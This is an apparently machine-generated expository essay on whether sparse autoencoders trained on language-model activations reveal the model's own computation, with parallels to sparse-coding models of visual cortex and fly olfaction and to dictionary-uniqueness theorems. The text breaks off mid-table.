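# Does a faithful sparse reconstruction show what a model actually computes with?

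## Sparse reconstruction and the claims built on it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It reconstructs that activity as a sum of a few learned components, chosen from thousands or millions. Many components have meanings that people easily recognise. For example, one responds to text in Arabic script and another to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Since 2023 SAEs have been popular in interpretability research, which studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers often infer from a good reconstruction that the components are the concepts the model itself works with, but this inference involves more steps than it seems to.

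### Neurons, directions and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Each layer computes new numbers from the ones it receives, and the model turns the final layer's list into a probability for each possible next token. In a small model such as Pythia-70M, each list has 512 numbers.

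Most entries, or neurons, don't stand for a single thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the image classifier Inception v1, a single neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and a list of them gives very little idea of what the network is doing.

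The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues worked out in detail in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). It assumes that each feature, meaning a property that the network itself represents, corresponds to a direction in activation space. An activation is then a sum of these directions, each weighted by how strongly its feature is present. It also assumes that the network has more features than dimensions. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly so. Directions that aren't exactly at right angles can interfere, so that when one feature is active, others with slightly similar directions look slightly active too. This interference does little harm if only a few features are present at once, and a non-linear step can remove the small false signals.

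Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. One network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When the features became rare, it represented additional ones at oblique angles. Superposition is a fact in these toy networks, since the experimenters made the features themselves. They called it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

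The polysemantic neurons that motivate SAEs are consistent with the superposition hypothesis but do not establish it, because they can arise without any superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that features may just lie at an angle to the neurons. Noise during training can also spread one feature over several neurons. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which training favours a neuron with two meanings. A single neuron is either on or off, and four equally likely situations, A, B, C and D, are each followed by a different next token. If the neuron switches on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it switches on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

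### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose that activations really are sums of a few directions from a long list. Then it may be possible to work back from a large number of activations to the list. Mathematicians call this problem sparse dictionary learning, and its best-known early use was Olshausen and Field's model of the visual cortex. An SAE is a cheap, approximate way of attacking it, in two steps:

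z = f(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the activation. For each latent (one unit of the SAE), the encoder takes a weighted sum of the entries of x, adds a bias, and applies a function f, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, z, is a long list of mostly zeros. The decoder then multiplies each active latent's direction by the latent's entry in z and adds up the results to give the reconstruction x̂. The latents' directions are the columns of W_dec and together form the dictionary, which usually has many more directions than the activation has entries. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions.

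Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small, averaged over a great many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, grows in proportion to the total latent activity, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, an SAE with enough latents could copy activations without disentangling anything. But the penalty also pulls all the latents' values towards zero, including those that should be large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this with TopK, in which the encoder keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the squared error alone.

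Neither version of the loss measures what the model does next. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that squared error allocates capacity according to distance in activation space. So leaving out a property that shifts the activation only slightly adds little to the loss, even if a later layer depends on it heavily.

Two numbers describe the result. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Explained variance compares the SAE's squared error with the error of always guessing the average activation:

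explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − average x‖²)

A perfect copy scores 1, and a copy no better than the average scores 0.

A case small enough to work by hand has activations of two numbers and an SAE of three latents, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8). Let the encoder use the same three vectors for its weighted sums, and let all biases be zero. For the activation (2, 0.5) the sums are 2, then −1.2 + 0.4 = −0.8, then −1.2 − 0.4 = −1.6. ReLU keeps the 2 and removes the negative values, so the decoder returns 2 × d₁ = (2, 0). The copy misses by 0.5 in the second entry, a squared error of 0.25. Two more activations go the same way:

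| Activation x | Code z | Reconstruction x̂ | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| (−1, 1.5) | (0, 1.8, 0) | (−1.08, 1.44) | 0.01 | 3.25 |
| (−1, −2) | (0, 0, 2.2) | (−1.32, −1.76) | 0.16 | 5.00 |

One latent is active each time, so L0 is 1. The average of the three activations is (0, 0), and their distances from it add up to 12.5. The errors add up to 0.42, so the explained variance is 1 − 0.42/12.5, or about 0.97. The example is also a small case of superposition, in which three directions share two dimensions and ReLU removes the overlap.

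Real SAEs do less well. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three of them on a middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million latents, but roughly 65% of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, which makes for a very short description, but the reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance unexplained.

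### Two meanings of "faithful"

The literature on SAEs uses "faithful" in two senses. When Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, write of an SAE that "faithfully reconstructs activations", they mean that its output closely matches the original activations. When Templeton and colleagues ask whether their latents "faithfully capture model computations", they are asking whether the latents take part in the steps by which the model gets from input to output. An SAE can reconstruct activations closely even if its latents take no part in those steps.

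A common test of a sparse reconstruction is to substitute it for the original activation, run the rest of the model, and measure how much the predictions worsen. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) define faithfulness by this test, and they state that it covers the model's predictions, not the meaning or causal role of individual latents.

How much damage a sparse reconstruction appears to do when it replaces a model's original activation depends on the measure. Gao and colleagues put the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE into OpenAI's GPT-4. The SAE scored 98.2% on the usual scale, where 0% is the loss after setting the activation to zero and 100% is the loss of the intact model. But with the reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. Gao and colleagues prefer the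 second measure because zeroing the activation is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well on the first.

However it is measured, a faithful reconstruction cannot by itself show that the model computes with the SAE's features. Later layers receive only the sum x̂, not the separate terms the SAE added to make it. If the reconstruction were perfect, the model would behave exactly as before no matter how that sum was divided into parts, even if the parts had nothing to do with how the model works.

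### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the route from a good copy to the model's workings looks like this:

1. A few latents rebuild the activation closely.
2. A sparse dictionary that does so consists of the network's own features.
3. Later layers use those features.
4. The interactions of those features are the network's mechanism.

Authors rarely set out all four together, but they do draw the inference. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, reason from superposition that "we may be able to recover the network's features" by finding directions that sparsely reconstruct each activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that latents are "commonly interpreted as features used by the model during its computation", which combines premises 2 and 3. Careful authors hedge the inference,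 as Cunningham and colleagues did with "may". Bricken and colleagues were openly agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought their results suggested the former. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged in their abstract that they had no rigorous way to test whether their latents capture the model's computations.

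An SAE can be useful even if the argument fails. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, defend SAEs as tools for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for, such as what makes readers click on a headline, but grant that simpler methods often detect a concept specified in advance better. A list of candidate concepts can be worth having whether or not the model computes with them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, also distinguishes usefulness from three other outcomes, none of which implies another or is implied by usefulness: recovering the right structure, describing a latent's meaning correctly, and identifying computations the model uses.

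The first premise is that the reconstruction is a close copy. Anyone with an SAE and fresh activations can measure this by computing L0 and explained variance. It is still unclear how close is close enough, and whether the missing part contains something the model needs (see *Reconstruction error and what later layers read*). Gao and colleagues note that even a perfect reconstruction can reveal no structure. An SAE with infinitely many latents could rebuild every activation perfectly with just one latent active, by having a direction for every possible activation.

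**The network's own features.** The best argument for the second premise is that if only a few latents may be active, wrong directions ought to make the reconstruction worse. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) sets out this argument and goes on to test it. The small example above supports it up to a point. Turning d₁ from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), in both the encoder and the decoder, raises the error on the first activation from 0.25 to 0.64. But the loss pulls directions towards whatever fits the activations. A smaller turn, which points d₁ exactly along (2, 0.5), reduces the error on that activation to zero, whether or not the network has a feature there.

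Cunningham and colleagues also cite, in support, theory and experiments in which reconstruction with an L1 penalty recovers the vectors that generated the data. Such results hold only under certain conditions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes, for example, that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against, so the evidence has to come from artificial activations with known features, comparison with untrained dictionaries, and agreement between separate training runs. Bricken and colleagues trained two small transformers from different random starting points and found a latent for Arabic script in each, with activity that correlated at 0.91. The match is unlikely to be an accident of one run, but it could still be partly due to the text, which was the same for both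 models (see *Sparse coding models of the visual cortex*, *Why low reconstruction error does not single out one set of features* and *Tests with known features, random dictionaries and untrained networks*).

**Use by later layers.** Bricken and colleagues recognized that the third premise could fail. An SAE learns from activations alone, so its latents could in theory reflect patterns in the training text that have no bearing on what the network does. To reduce this risk, they avoided more powerful dictionary-learning methods, which might recover information that the model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder closely resembles the model's own layers, so those layers could plausibly extract the same information, but the resemblance doesn't show that they do. Bricken and colleagues also removed the Arabic-script latent's contribution from the activation, which made the model worse at predicting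 Arabic-script tokens. This is much better evidence, although it comes from a one-layer model, where a latent acts on the output almost directly and hardly any computation follows. In deeper models, it is harder to show use by ablating or steering a latent, because more computation separates the latent from the output (see *Decodable but unused information in the brain*, *Reconstruction error and what later layers read* and *What ablating or steering a single latent shows*).

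The last premise, about mechanism, needs the most evidence. It concerns how features act on one another, so studying latents one at a time cannot establish it. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a mechanistic role. Latents that are active together, or a change in behaviour without proper controls, count as weak evidence. A targeted intervention with the predicted effect counts as moderate. Stronger evidence requires changed inputs that isolate the meaning in question, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of whether the model could have reached the same output by another path. On that scale, a striking steering demonstration is only moderate evidence. Some researchers try to imitate the computation itself with transcoders, sparse networks that learn to predict a layer's output from its input, but a transcoder may not compute that output the way the model does (see *Whether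 a sparse replacement computes the same way as the model* and *Claims that a model reasons or plans*).

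## Sparse coding models of the visual cortex

Neuroscientists faced a similar question about the brain long before SAEs were trained on language models. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that an algorithm for reconstructing photographs from a few active units develops units much like certain neurons in the visual cortex. This raised the possibility that the cortex encodes images in the same way, which researchers have been testing ever since.

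These models concern the simple cells of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the view it responds to and the pattern of light and dark that drives it there. A simple cell's receptive field is localized (it covers a small part of the view), oriented (it responds best to edges at a particular angle) and bandpass (it responds best to detail of a particular coarseness).

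### How the model works

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, assumed that a small patch of an image is a weighted sum of simpler patterns:

I(x, y) = Σ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

Here I(x, y) is the brightness at one point of the patch. Each φᵢ is a basis function, a pattern the size of the patch, and the coefficient aᵢ sets how much of it goes into the sum. The basis functions correspond to an SAE's dictionary, and the coefficients to the values of its latents. The algorithm looks for basis functions and coefficients that make the following energy small, where Î is the reconstructed patch:

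E = Σ (I − Î)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first sum runs over the pixels and measures the error. The second runs over the coefficients and penalizes activity spread across many of them, while σ only sets the scale. Olshausen and Field tried several penalties, including log(1 + x²) and |x|, the L1 penalty used in SAEs, and got similar results. With the logarithm and σ = 1, the penalty is ln 5 ≈ 1.61 for a single coefficient of 2 and 2 ln 3 ≈ 2.20 for two coefficients of √2, which have the same total squared size.

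For each patch, the units settle on their coefficients by competing:

rate of change of aᵢ = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ aⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ)

The drive bᵢ measures how well the patch matches φᵢ, and Cᵢⱼ measures the overlap between φᵢ and φⱼ. An active unit therefore suppresses others with similar basis functions. A two-pixel example uses φ₁ = (1, 0) and φ₂ = (0.8, 0.6), with the L1 penalty, σ = 1 and λ = 0.1. The patch (2, 0) drives unit 1 with a strength of 2 and unit 2 with 1.6, so both would be active based on the match alone. But once unit 1 settles at 1.9, it subtracts 0.8 × 1.9 = 1.52 from unit 2's drive. The remaining 0.08 is less than the penalty of 0.1, so unit 2 stays inactive. An SAE's encoder computes every latent in one pass, without this interaction between units, so only its weights and biases can keep redundant latents inactive.

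After every 100 patches, the algorithm slightly adjusts each basis function in the direction that would have reduced the remaining error. After many repetitions, the basis functions can rebuild the patches with few active units.

Olshausen and Field first tested the algorithm on artificial images, each composed of a few patterns from a known set. It recovered the patterns, even overlapping ones. They then trained 192 basis functions on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten nature photographs taken in the American Northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, nearly all the functions were localized, oriented and bandpass. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells, and they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells. The reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance, or an explained variance of 0.9.

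Sparseness mattered to this result. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, can also rebuild image patches. But on natural images it produces patterns that spread across the whole patch, and most of them do not resemble any known receptive field in the cortex.

In a follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), Olshausen and Field considered codes with more basis functions than the input has dimensions. Many combinations of functions can then rebuild the same patch, and the sparsity penalty selects one that uses only the few it needs. As a result, a unit's response is no longer a weighted sum of the pixels. They offered this as a possible explanation for mild non-linearities in real simple cells, and used it to predict how neurons should interact when an animal looks at natural scenes.

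### From similar receptive fields to a claim about V1

Olshausen and Field concluded that preserving information and keeping the code sparse are together "sufficient to account for the principal spatial properties of simple cells". This means the two aims are enough for a model to produce such receptive fields. That V1 itself uses a sparse code is a further claim, which the subtitle of their 1997 paper put as a question, "a strategy employed by V1?" The further claim requires that other aims would not have led to the same receptive fields, that the model's receptive fields still resemble those of simple cells when measured in detail, and that V1's activity is sparse because sparseness serves the animal, not as a by-product of something else.

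The resemblance was still impressive evidence, because the algorithm was trained only on photographs and never fitted to recordings from neurons. Chance is a poor explanation for the resemblance. A better alternative is that the photographs largely determined what the algorithm learned.

Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation*, made the case for this alternative. Hebbian learning strengthens a connection when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. In its non-linear form, the change in a neuron's input weights w is

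Δw ∝ x f(wᵀx)

where x is the input and f is a non-linear function. The function f combines two things: how strongly the neuron fires for a given total input, and how its firing changes its connections. For a sparse coding model with a single unit, lowering the energy leads to the rule Δw ∝ xy − wy², where y is the unit's activity. The second term only rescales the weights, so the first one determines the shape of the receptive field. Since y is itself a non-linear function of wᵀx, this is non-linear Hebbian learning.

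Brito and Gerstner showed that the same holds for independent component analysis (ICA), a method for splitting a signal into statistically independent parts, and for several models of how real synapses change. The objectives of these models differ, and some models have no explicit objective. Yet of ten functions f that Brito and Gerstner tried on natural images, seven produced localized, oriented receptive fields. The other three were linear or symmetric.

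The structure of natural images explains why oriented filters appear. A small edge detector passed over a natural scene usually responds weakly but occasionally responds very strongly. A broad class of learning rules finds filters with such long-tailed responses, and in natural images those filters are localized edge detectors. Even a single neuron with no competitors and no restriction on how often it fires learns one. Brito and Gerstner concluded that oriented filters are not evidence for one proposed aim over another, and called the result "indeterminacy at the computational level".

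The successful rules do all favor long-tailed responses, which is sparseness in a modest sense. But a neuron can rarely respond strongly and still not belong to a population that reconstructs the image from as few active neurons as possible. The receptive fields are much better evidence for rare strong responses than for this kind of reconstruction.

### The match in detail

The resemblance was also looser than it first appeared. In 2002, Dario Ringach compared the early models' receptive fields with measured ones and found the models' too uniform, as Rehn and Sommer (2007) recount in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*. Nearly all of the models' fields were edge detectors, while the cortex of cats and monkeys also contains small round receptive fields with no orientation and others with many alternating light and dark stripes.

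Rehn and Sommer suspected that the form of the sparseness penalty was the problem. Olshausen and Field's penalties keep activity low but allow many units to be slightly active. Rehn and Sommer instead applied a fixed penalty θ to every active unit, whatever its level of activity. A unit with activity a can lower the energy by at most a²/2 before the penalty, so activating it can lower the total only if |a| exceeds √(2θ). Units are therefore either silent or clearly active. The two kinds of penalty differ much as L1 and TopK SAEs do, although TopK fixes the number of active latents rather than the penalty for each.

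Rehn and Sommer trained both kinds of model on patches of the same size, with three times as many units as input dimensions, and compared the results with 146 receptive fields from monkey V1. For each model, they chose the penalty strength that gave the closest match to the monkey data, so some of the agreement came from this tuning. The model with a fixed penalty for each active unit reproduced the round and many-striped shapes, while Olshausen and Field's model missed them despite the same tuning.

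The penalty may not have been the crucial difference. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A sparse coding model with synaptically local plasticity and spiking neurons*, mention an L1 model that showed the same qualitative variety of shapes once it had at least four times as many units as pixels. Brito and Gerstner likewise found that the number of neurons and the preprocessing of the images can affect the shapes more than the choice of learning rule. So even a good match to the full range of shapes is weak evidence for a particular objective. Rehn and Sommer acknowledged that models with quite different objectives, including some that learn features that change slowly over time, also produce similar receptive fields. They proposed comparing all such models with the measurements in the same quantitative way.

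Zylberberg and colleagues addressed another objection, that the brain may be unable to run these algorithms. In the earlier models, the change at one connection depends on the error of the whole reconstruction, which in turn depends on the activity and weights of every other unit. A synapse is unlikely to have that information, although Olshausen and Field had described their learning rule as one that a local network could implement. Zylberberg and colleagues built a network of 1,536 spiking neurons in which each connection changes according to the activity at its two ends and its own current strength. Neurons that fire together too often inhibit each other more. Each neuron also raises its firing threshold if its average firing rate exceeds a target, which they set at 0.05 spikes per image.

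When trained on natural images, the network developed the full variety of receptive fields. Zylberberg and colleagues also proved that when activity is sparse and uncorrelated, the local rule approximates the earlier non-local one on average. This removes a reason to think V1 could not learn a sparse code, but recordings are needed to show whether it does.

### Measuring sparseness in V1

Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, recorded from 61 V1 neurons in two awake macaques. The monkeys watched movies that imitated what reaches a neuron's receptive field as the eyes move over a natural scene. Vinje and Gallant measured how selective each neuron was with

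S = [1 − (mean response)² / mean of (response²)] / (1 − 1/n)

where n is the number of movie frames. A neuron that responds equally to every frame scores 0%, and one that responds to a single frame scores 100%. With four frames, responses of 2, 2, 0 and 0 give (1 − 1/2)/(1 − 1/4), or about 67%.

The average sparseness score was 41% when the movie covered only the receptive field proper, and 62% when the movie was four times as wide and also covered the surrounding area. Stimuli in the surrounding area don't normally drive the neuron by themselves, but they change its response, mostly by suppressing it. Pairs of neurons also responded less alike to the larger movies. A sparse coding model with competing units should behave roughly this way, and Vinje and Gallant concluded that V1 uses a sparse code matched to the structure of natural scenes.

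One of their controls weakens the last part of that conclusion. While recording from 22 of the neurons, they also showed sequences of gratings (artificial striped patterns), and the scores did not differ significantly from those for natural movies. The surround makes responses more selective, but apparently not only for the natural scenes to which the code is supposed to be adapted.

S measures lifetime sparseness, the sparseness of one neuron's responses across many images. A code that uses few neurons for each image has population sparseness, which is harder to measure because it requires recording from many neurons at once. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*, measured it in two awake macaques by imaging 1,225 neurons in one and 982 in the other while showing them 2,250 natural images. For a given image, about 0.5%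 of the neurons responded at more than half of their own peak level.

Weaker responses also carried information. A decoder, a statistical model that guesses the image from neural activity, used all the neurons to pick the right image out of 2,250 54% of the time for one monkey and 38% for the other. With only the strongest 0.5% of responses, it still reached 28% and 21%, which is remarkably good for so few. But it needed the top 30 to 40% to come within 1% of its full performance. V1 activity therefore has a very sharp peak, but the information about the image is not confined to a handful of neurons.

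Measures like these can also mislead, because they assume that different images activate unrelated sets of neurons. *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* (Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno, 2021) examined recordings from several areas of macaque cortex, including V1, and found that population responses to different stimuli were highly correlated. Such correlations can make activity look statistically sparse even when the code isn't.

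Even if neural activity is truly sparse, its sparseness may not have a purpose of its own, because a neuron that is selective for any reason will be silent most of the time. Berkes, White and Fiser (2009) argued in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* that a single measured value can't show what sparseness is for, because nobody knows how sparse an optimal code should be. They instead tested whether sparseness changes in the direction that sparse coding theory predicts.

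Berkes and colleagues' first prediction was that if V1 learns to represent natural scenes sparsely, its activity should become sparser as an animal gains visual experience, as activity did in their simulation of a sparse coding model. They analysed recordings from 15 ferrets watching a movie. The ferrets ranged in age from about 30 days, when their eyes open, to 151 days, when they are adults. All three measures of sparseness fell with age, with correlations between −0.65 and −0.79.

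The other prediction concerned anaesthesia and depends on competition between units. Suppose two units must represent an input of 2, so that x₁ + 1.3x₂ = 2. The sparse solutions are x₁ = 2 with x₂ silent, or x₂ ≈ 1.54 with x₁ silent. To reach either one, the units must inhibit each other. If the inhibition weakens, both respond and the code becomes less sparse. The anaesthetic isoflurane is thought to disrupt connections within the cortex while leaving most of the input from the eyes intact, so it should make activity in V1 less sparse. In three rats, recorded awake and at four depths of anaesthesia, sparseness increased under anaesthesia instead.

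Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, showed that the ferret result is compatible with sparse coding. A sparse coding model settles at a level of sparseness set by its parameters, so if it starts out above that level, its sparseness falls as it learns. They demonstrated this with their own spiking network and with Olshausen and Field's original program, where starting with weaker basis functions was enough. Weak basis functions need large coefficients to rebuild an image, and the penalty on large coefficients silences many units, so activity starts out very sparse. As the basis functions grow stronger, more units become active. The receptive fields of the spiking network matched those of macaques equally well whether sparseness had risen or fallen during learning.

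This means the ferret result doesn't refute the theory. But if sparseness can rise or fall during learning, the direction of change can't support the theory either. The reply also doesn't explain the rat result, and Zylberberg and DeWeese granted that differences between awake and anaesthetized animals may be a further challenge.

Isoflurane lowered the rats' firing rates overall, and if it did so by silencing weak responses, sparseness would rise whatever the code is for, which weakens the rat evidence. *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* (2022) provides some evidence in the other direction, reporting that in animals awake throughout, V1 cells respond more selectively during active viewing than during passive viewing of a flashed image. Passive viewing is very different from anaesthesia, though, so the two results don't directly conflict.

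### A causal test in flies

None of these experiments tested whether changing the sparseness of a code leaves the animal worse off, but researchers have tested this in the fruit fly's sense of smell. An odour activates a large share of the fly's projection neurons, which pass the signal to about 2,000 Kenyon cells in the mushroom body. Only 5 to 10% of these cells respond to any one odour. When the fly learns that an odour goes with an electric shock, the connections from the active Kenyon cells to certain output neurons change. If another odour activates many of the same cells, the fly should confuse the two.

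Lin, Bygrave and colleagues (2014), in *Sparse, Decorrelated Odor Coding in the Mushroom Body Enhances Learned Odor Discrimination*, traced the sparseness to a single large neuron on each side of the brain, called APL. Kenyon cells excite APL, which then inhibits all of them. The researchers gave APL a protein that stops it from releasing its transmitter when the fly is warm, so warming the fly switched off the inhibition. More Kenyon cells then responded to most odours, and their responses to different odours became more alike.

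For the behavioural test, Lin and colleagues used two mixtures of the same two chemicals, in ratios of 1:4 and 4:1, and a third odour that activates few neurons and has little in common with either mixture. With APL blocked, the Kenyon cells' responses to the two mixtures overlapped more, while the overlap with the third odour didn't change. The flies could no longer learn to tell the similar odours apart but still learned to distinguish dissimilar ones, so a general loss of smell or memory is an unlikely explanation.

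Blocking APL provides a much stronger kind of evidence than anything available for V1, although it makes responses larger as well as less sparse. A different manipulation supports the same conclusion. Parnas, Manoim and Lin (2024), in *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*, describe experiments in which giving each Kenyon cell more inputs also raised its activity and made flies worse at discriminating similar odours.

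Earlier experiments on APL gave less clear results. *A single GABAergic neuron mediates feedback of odor-evoked signals* recounts that reducing APL's production of its transmitter improved simple odour learning but impaired relearning when the experimenters swapped the odours' roles. Lin and colleagues note that such methods probably left some inhibition in place and may have affected other neurons.

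Sparseness helps the fly keep memories of different odours apart, but more of it isn't always better. Parnas and colleagues note that a code with one cell per odour would fail whenever that cell did, and that some overlap helps the fly treat similar odours alike. Nothing in the experiment requires the fly to reconstruct the original smell from its Kenyon cells, or the cells to represent the basic components of odours. A sparse code can therefore be useful to an animal even if the reconstruction term in Olshausen and Field's energy function doesn't describe anything in its brain.

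### A coding objective and a fitted description

Sparse coding in the cortex was a hypothesis about what the neurons' code is for. The model's units stood for neurons, and its energy stood for something that evolution and experience had supposedly optimized. Recordings could therefore have refuted the hypothesis, for example by showing that activity in V1 is dense.

Researchers fit an SAE to a language model's activations after the model has been trained to predict text, and nothing in that training rewards the model for making its activations easy to rebuild from a few parts. The SAE's latents are sparse because the L1 penalty or TopK makes them so. A low L0 on its own is therefore mostly a fact about the SAE, whereas Tang and colleagues' 0.5% was a discovery about V1. The SAE's fit is also less surprising, because it learns from the activations it is supposed to explain, whereas Olshausen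 and Field's algorithm learned from photographs and came out resembling neurons it had no access to.

SAEs could still work despite this difference. The artificial images on which Olshausen and Field first tested their algorithm had no purpose, but the algorithm recovered the underlying patterns because each image really was a sum of a few of them. An SAE could likewise succeed if activations are sums of a few features. The superposition hypothesis gives a reason to expect that they are, without assuming that sparseness is a goal of the language model. But the case for SAEs then depends on whether activations are built that way, and a good reconstruction is weaker evidence for this than it looks.

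Brito and Gerstner showed that edge detectors emerge from natural images under many learning rules, so finding them is better evidence about the images than about the rule. Latents may likewise reflect the text more than the model, which is why comparisons with untrained networks matter (see *Tests with known features, random dictionaries and untrained networks*).

Researchers can intervene on a language model much more easily than on a brain. Lin and colleagues needed elaborate genetics to silence APL, a single identified neuron in the fly, while anyone with access to a model's weights can record and change any activation. But it is harder to know what a change to a latent acts on, because the latent is a direction obtained by training the SAE and may not be a part of the model in the way that APL is a part of the fly's brain.

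## Why low reconstruction error does not single out one set of features

The second premise is that a sparse dictionary that closely reconstructs a network's activations consists of the network's own features. Whether this is true is partly a mathematical question. If activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, and some further conditions hold, only one dictionary fits them. When these conditions fail, a wrong dictionary can fit as well as the right one, or better.

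### When only one dictionary fits

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, studied data built from a hidden list of m directions, where each data point is a weighted sum of at most k of them. An observer who sees only the data finds a list of m directions that also rebuilds every point exactly, using at most k at a time. Their theorem gives conditions under which the observer's list must be the hidden one, up to order and scale. The data can't determine order or scale, because renumbering the directions, or doubling a direction's length while halving its weights, leaves every point unchanged.

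The idea behind the theorem is geometric. If k is 1, every data point lies on one of m lines through the origin, and those lines are the hidden directions. If k is 2, the points that mix the same two directions fill a plane, and two planes that share a direction meet in the line along it. The proof extends this step by step to larger k.

The uniqueness theorem requires the sums to be exact, with no noise. It also requires different sparse codes to give different data points, which is called the spark condition. This condition fails for the directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (1, 1)/√2 when k is 2, for example. The point (2, 1) is then both 2d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + √2 d₃, and the data give no reason to prefer either code. The data must also contain every combination of k directions, with enough points for each. In one version of the theorem, k + 1 randomly drawn points per combination are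 enough. With 100 directions and k = 3, there are 161,700 combinations, so 646,800 points are enough. An SAE with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time, has more than 10¹⁸⁰ possible combinations.

When the conditions hold, any method that reconstructs the data this sparsely has found the original directions, which is what the second premise requires.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) later relaxed some of the conditions in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*. They allowed for noise and proved that small errors in the reconstruction cause only proportionally small errors in the directions. They also showed that the data needn't contain every combination of directions, as long as the combinations that include a given direction have only that direction in common. For example, if 100 directions are arranged in a 10 × 10 grid and each data point mixes ten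 of them, the ten rows and ten columns are enough, because a row and a column share only one direction. The theorem still requires over 10¹⁴ points for each of these 20 combinations, though Hillar and Sommer mention computer experiments that succeeded with fewer points than their own theorem requires.

Real activations probably violate several of the remaining conditions. The guarantee for noisy data applies only below a certain level of error, and SAEs may well exceed it, given how much variance those trained on Claude 3 Sonnet left unexplained. Nobody knows how many features are active on a given token, and the number probably varies. Some features occur only alongside others, so every combination that includes one of these features also includes the same second feature.

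SAEs add another difficulty because they compute their codes in a single simple pass. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out that such an encoder may be too simple to find the codes described by the uniqueness theorems. They also prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reach the same accuracy while activating different latents on the same inputs. Two SAEs with identical dictionaries could therefore differ in which features they identify as present.

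Some guarantees apply specifically to SAEs, but they are narrow. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that a large enough SAE can fully recover the true features if they are so rare that hardly any two are active together and no two of their directions point partly the same way. But a token of ordinary text probably has many features at once. "Canada", for example, could have features for being a country, being in North America, being a noun and starting with C.

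All these theorems also assume that there are true features to find. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) observes that much of the theory assumes a particular process generates the data and then describes when one can recover the true factors. Such a theorem can't show that a language model's activations come from such a process.

### A wrong dictionary with a lower error

Suppose a network has two features, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), each with strength 1 when present. Feature a occurs alone on 50% of inputs, b occurs alone on 10%, and both occur on 40%. An SAE has two latents but can use only one per input. The table compares the true dictionary with one that replaces b with a blend of a and b.

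| Features present | Activation | Share of inputs | Squared error with {(1, 0), (0, 1)} | Squared error with {(1, 0), (1, 1)/√2} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a alone | (1, 0) | 50% | 0 | 0 |
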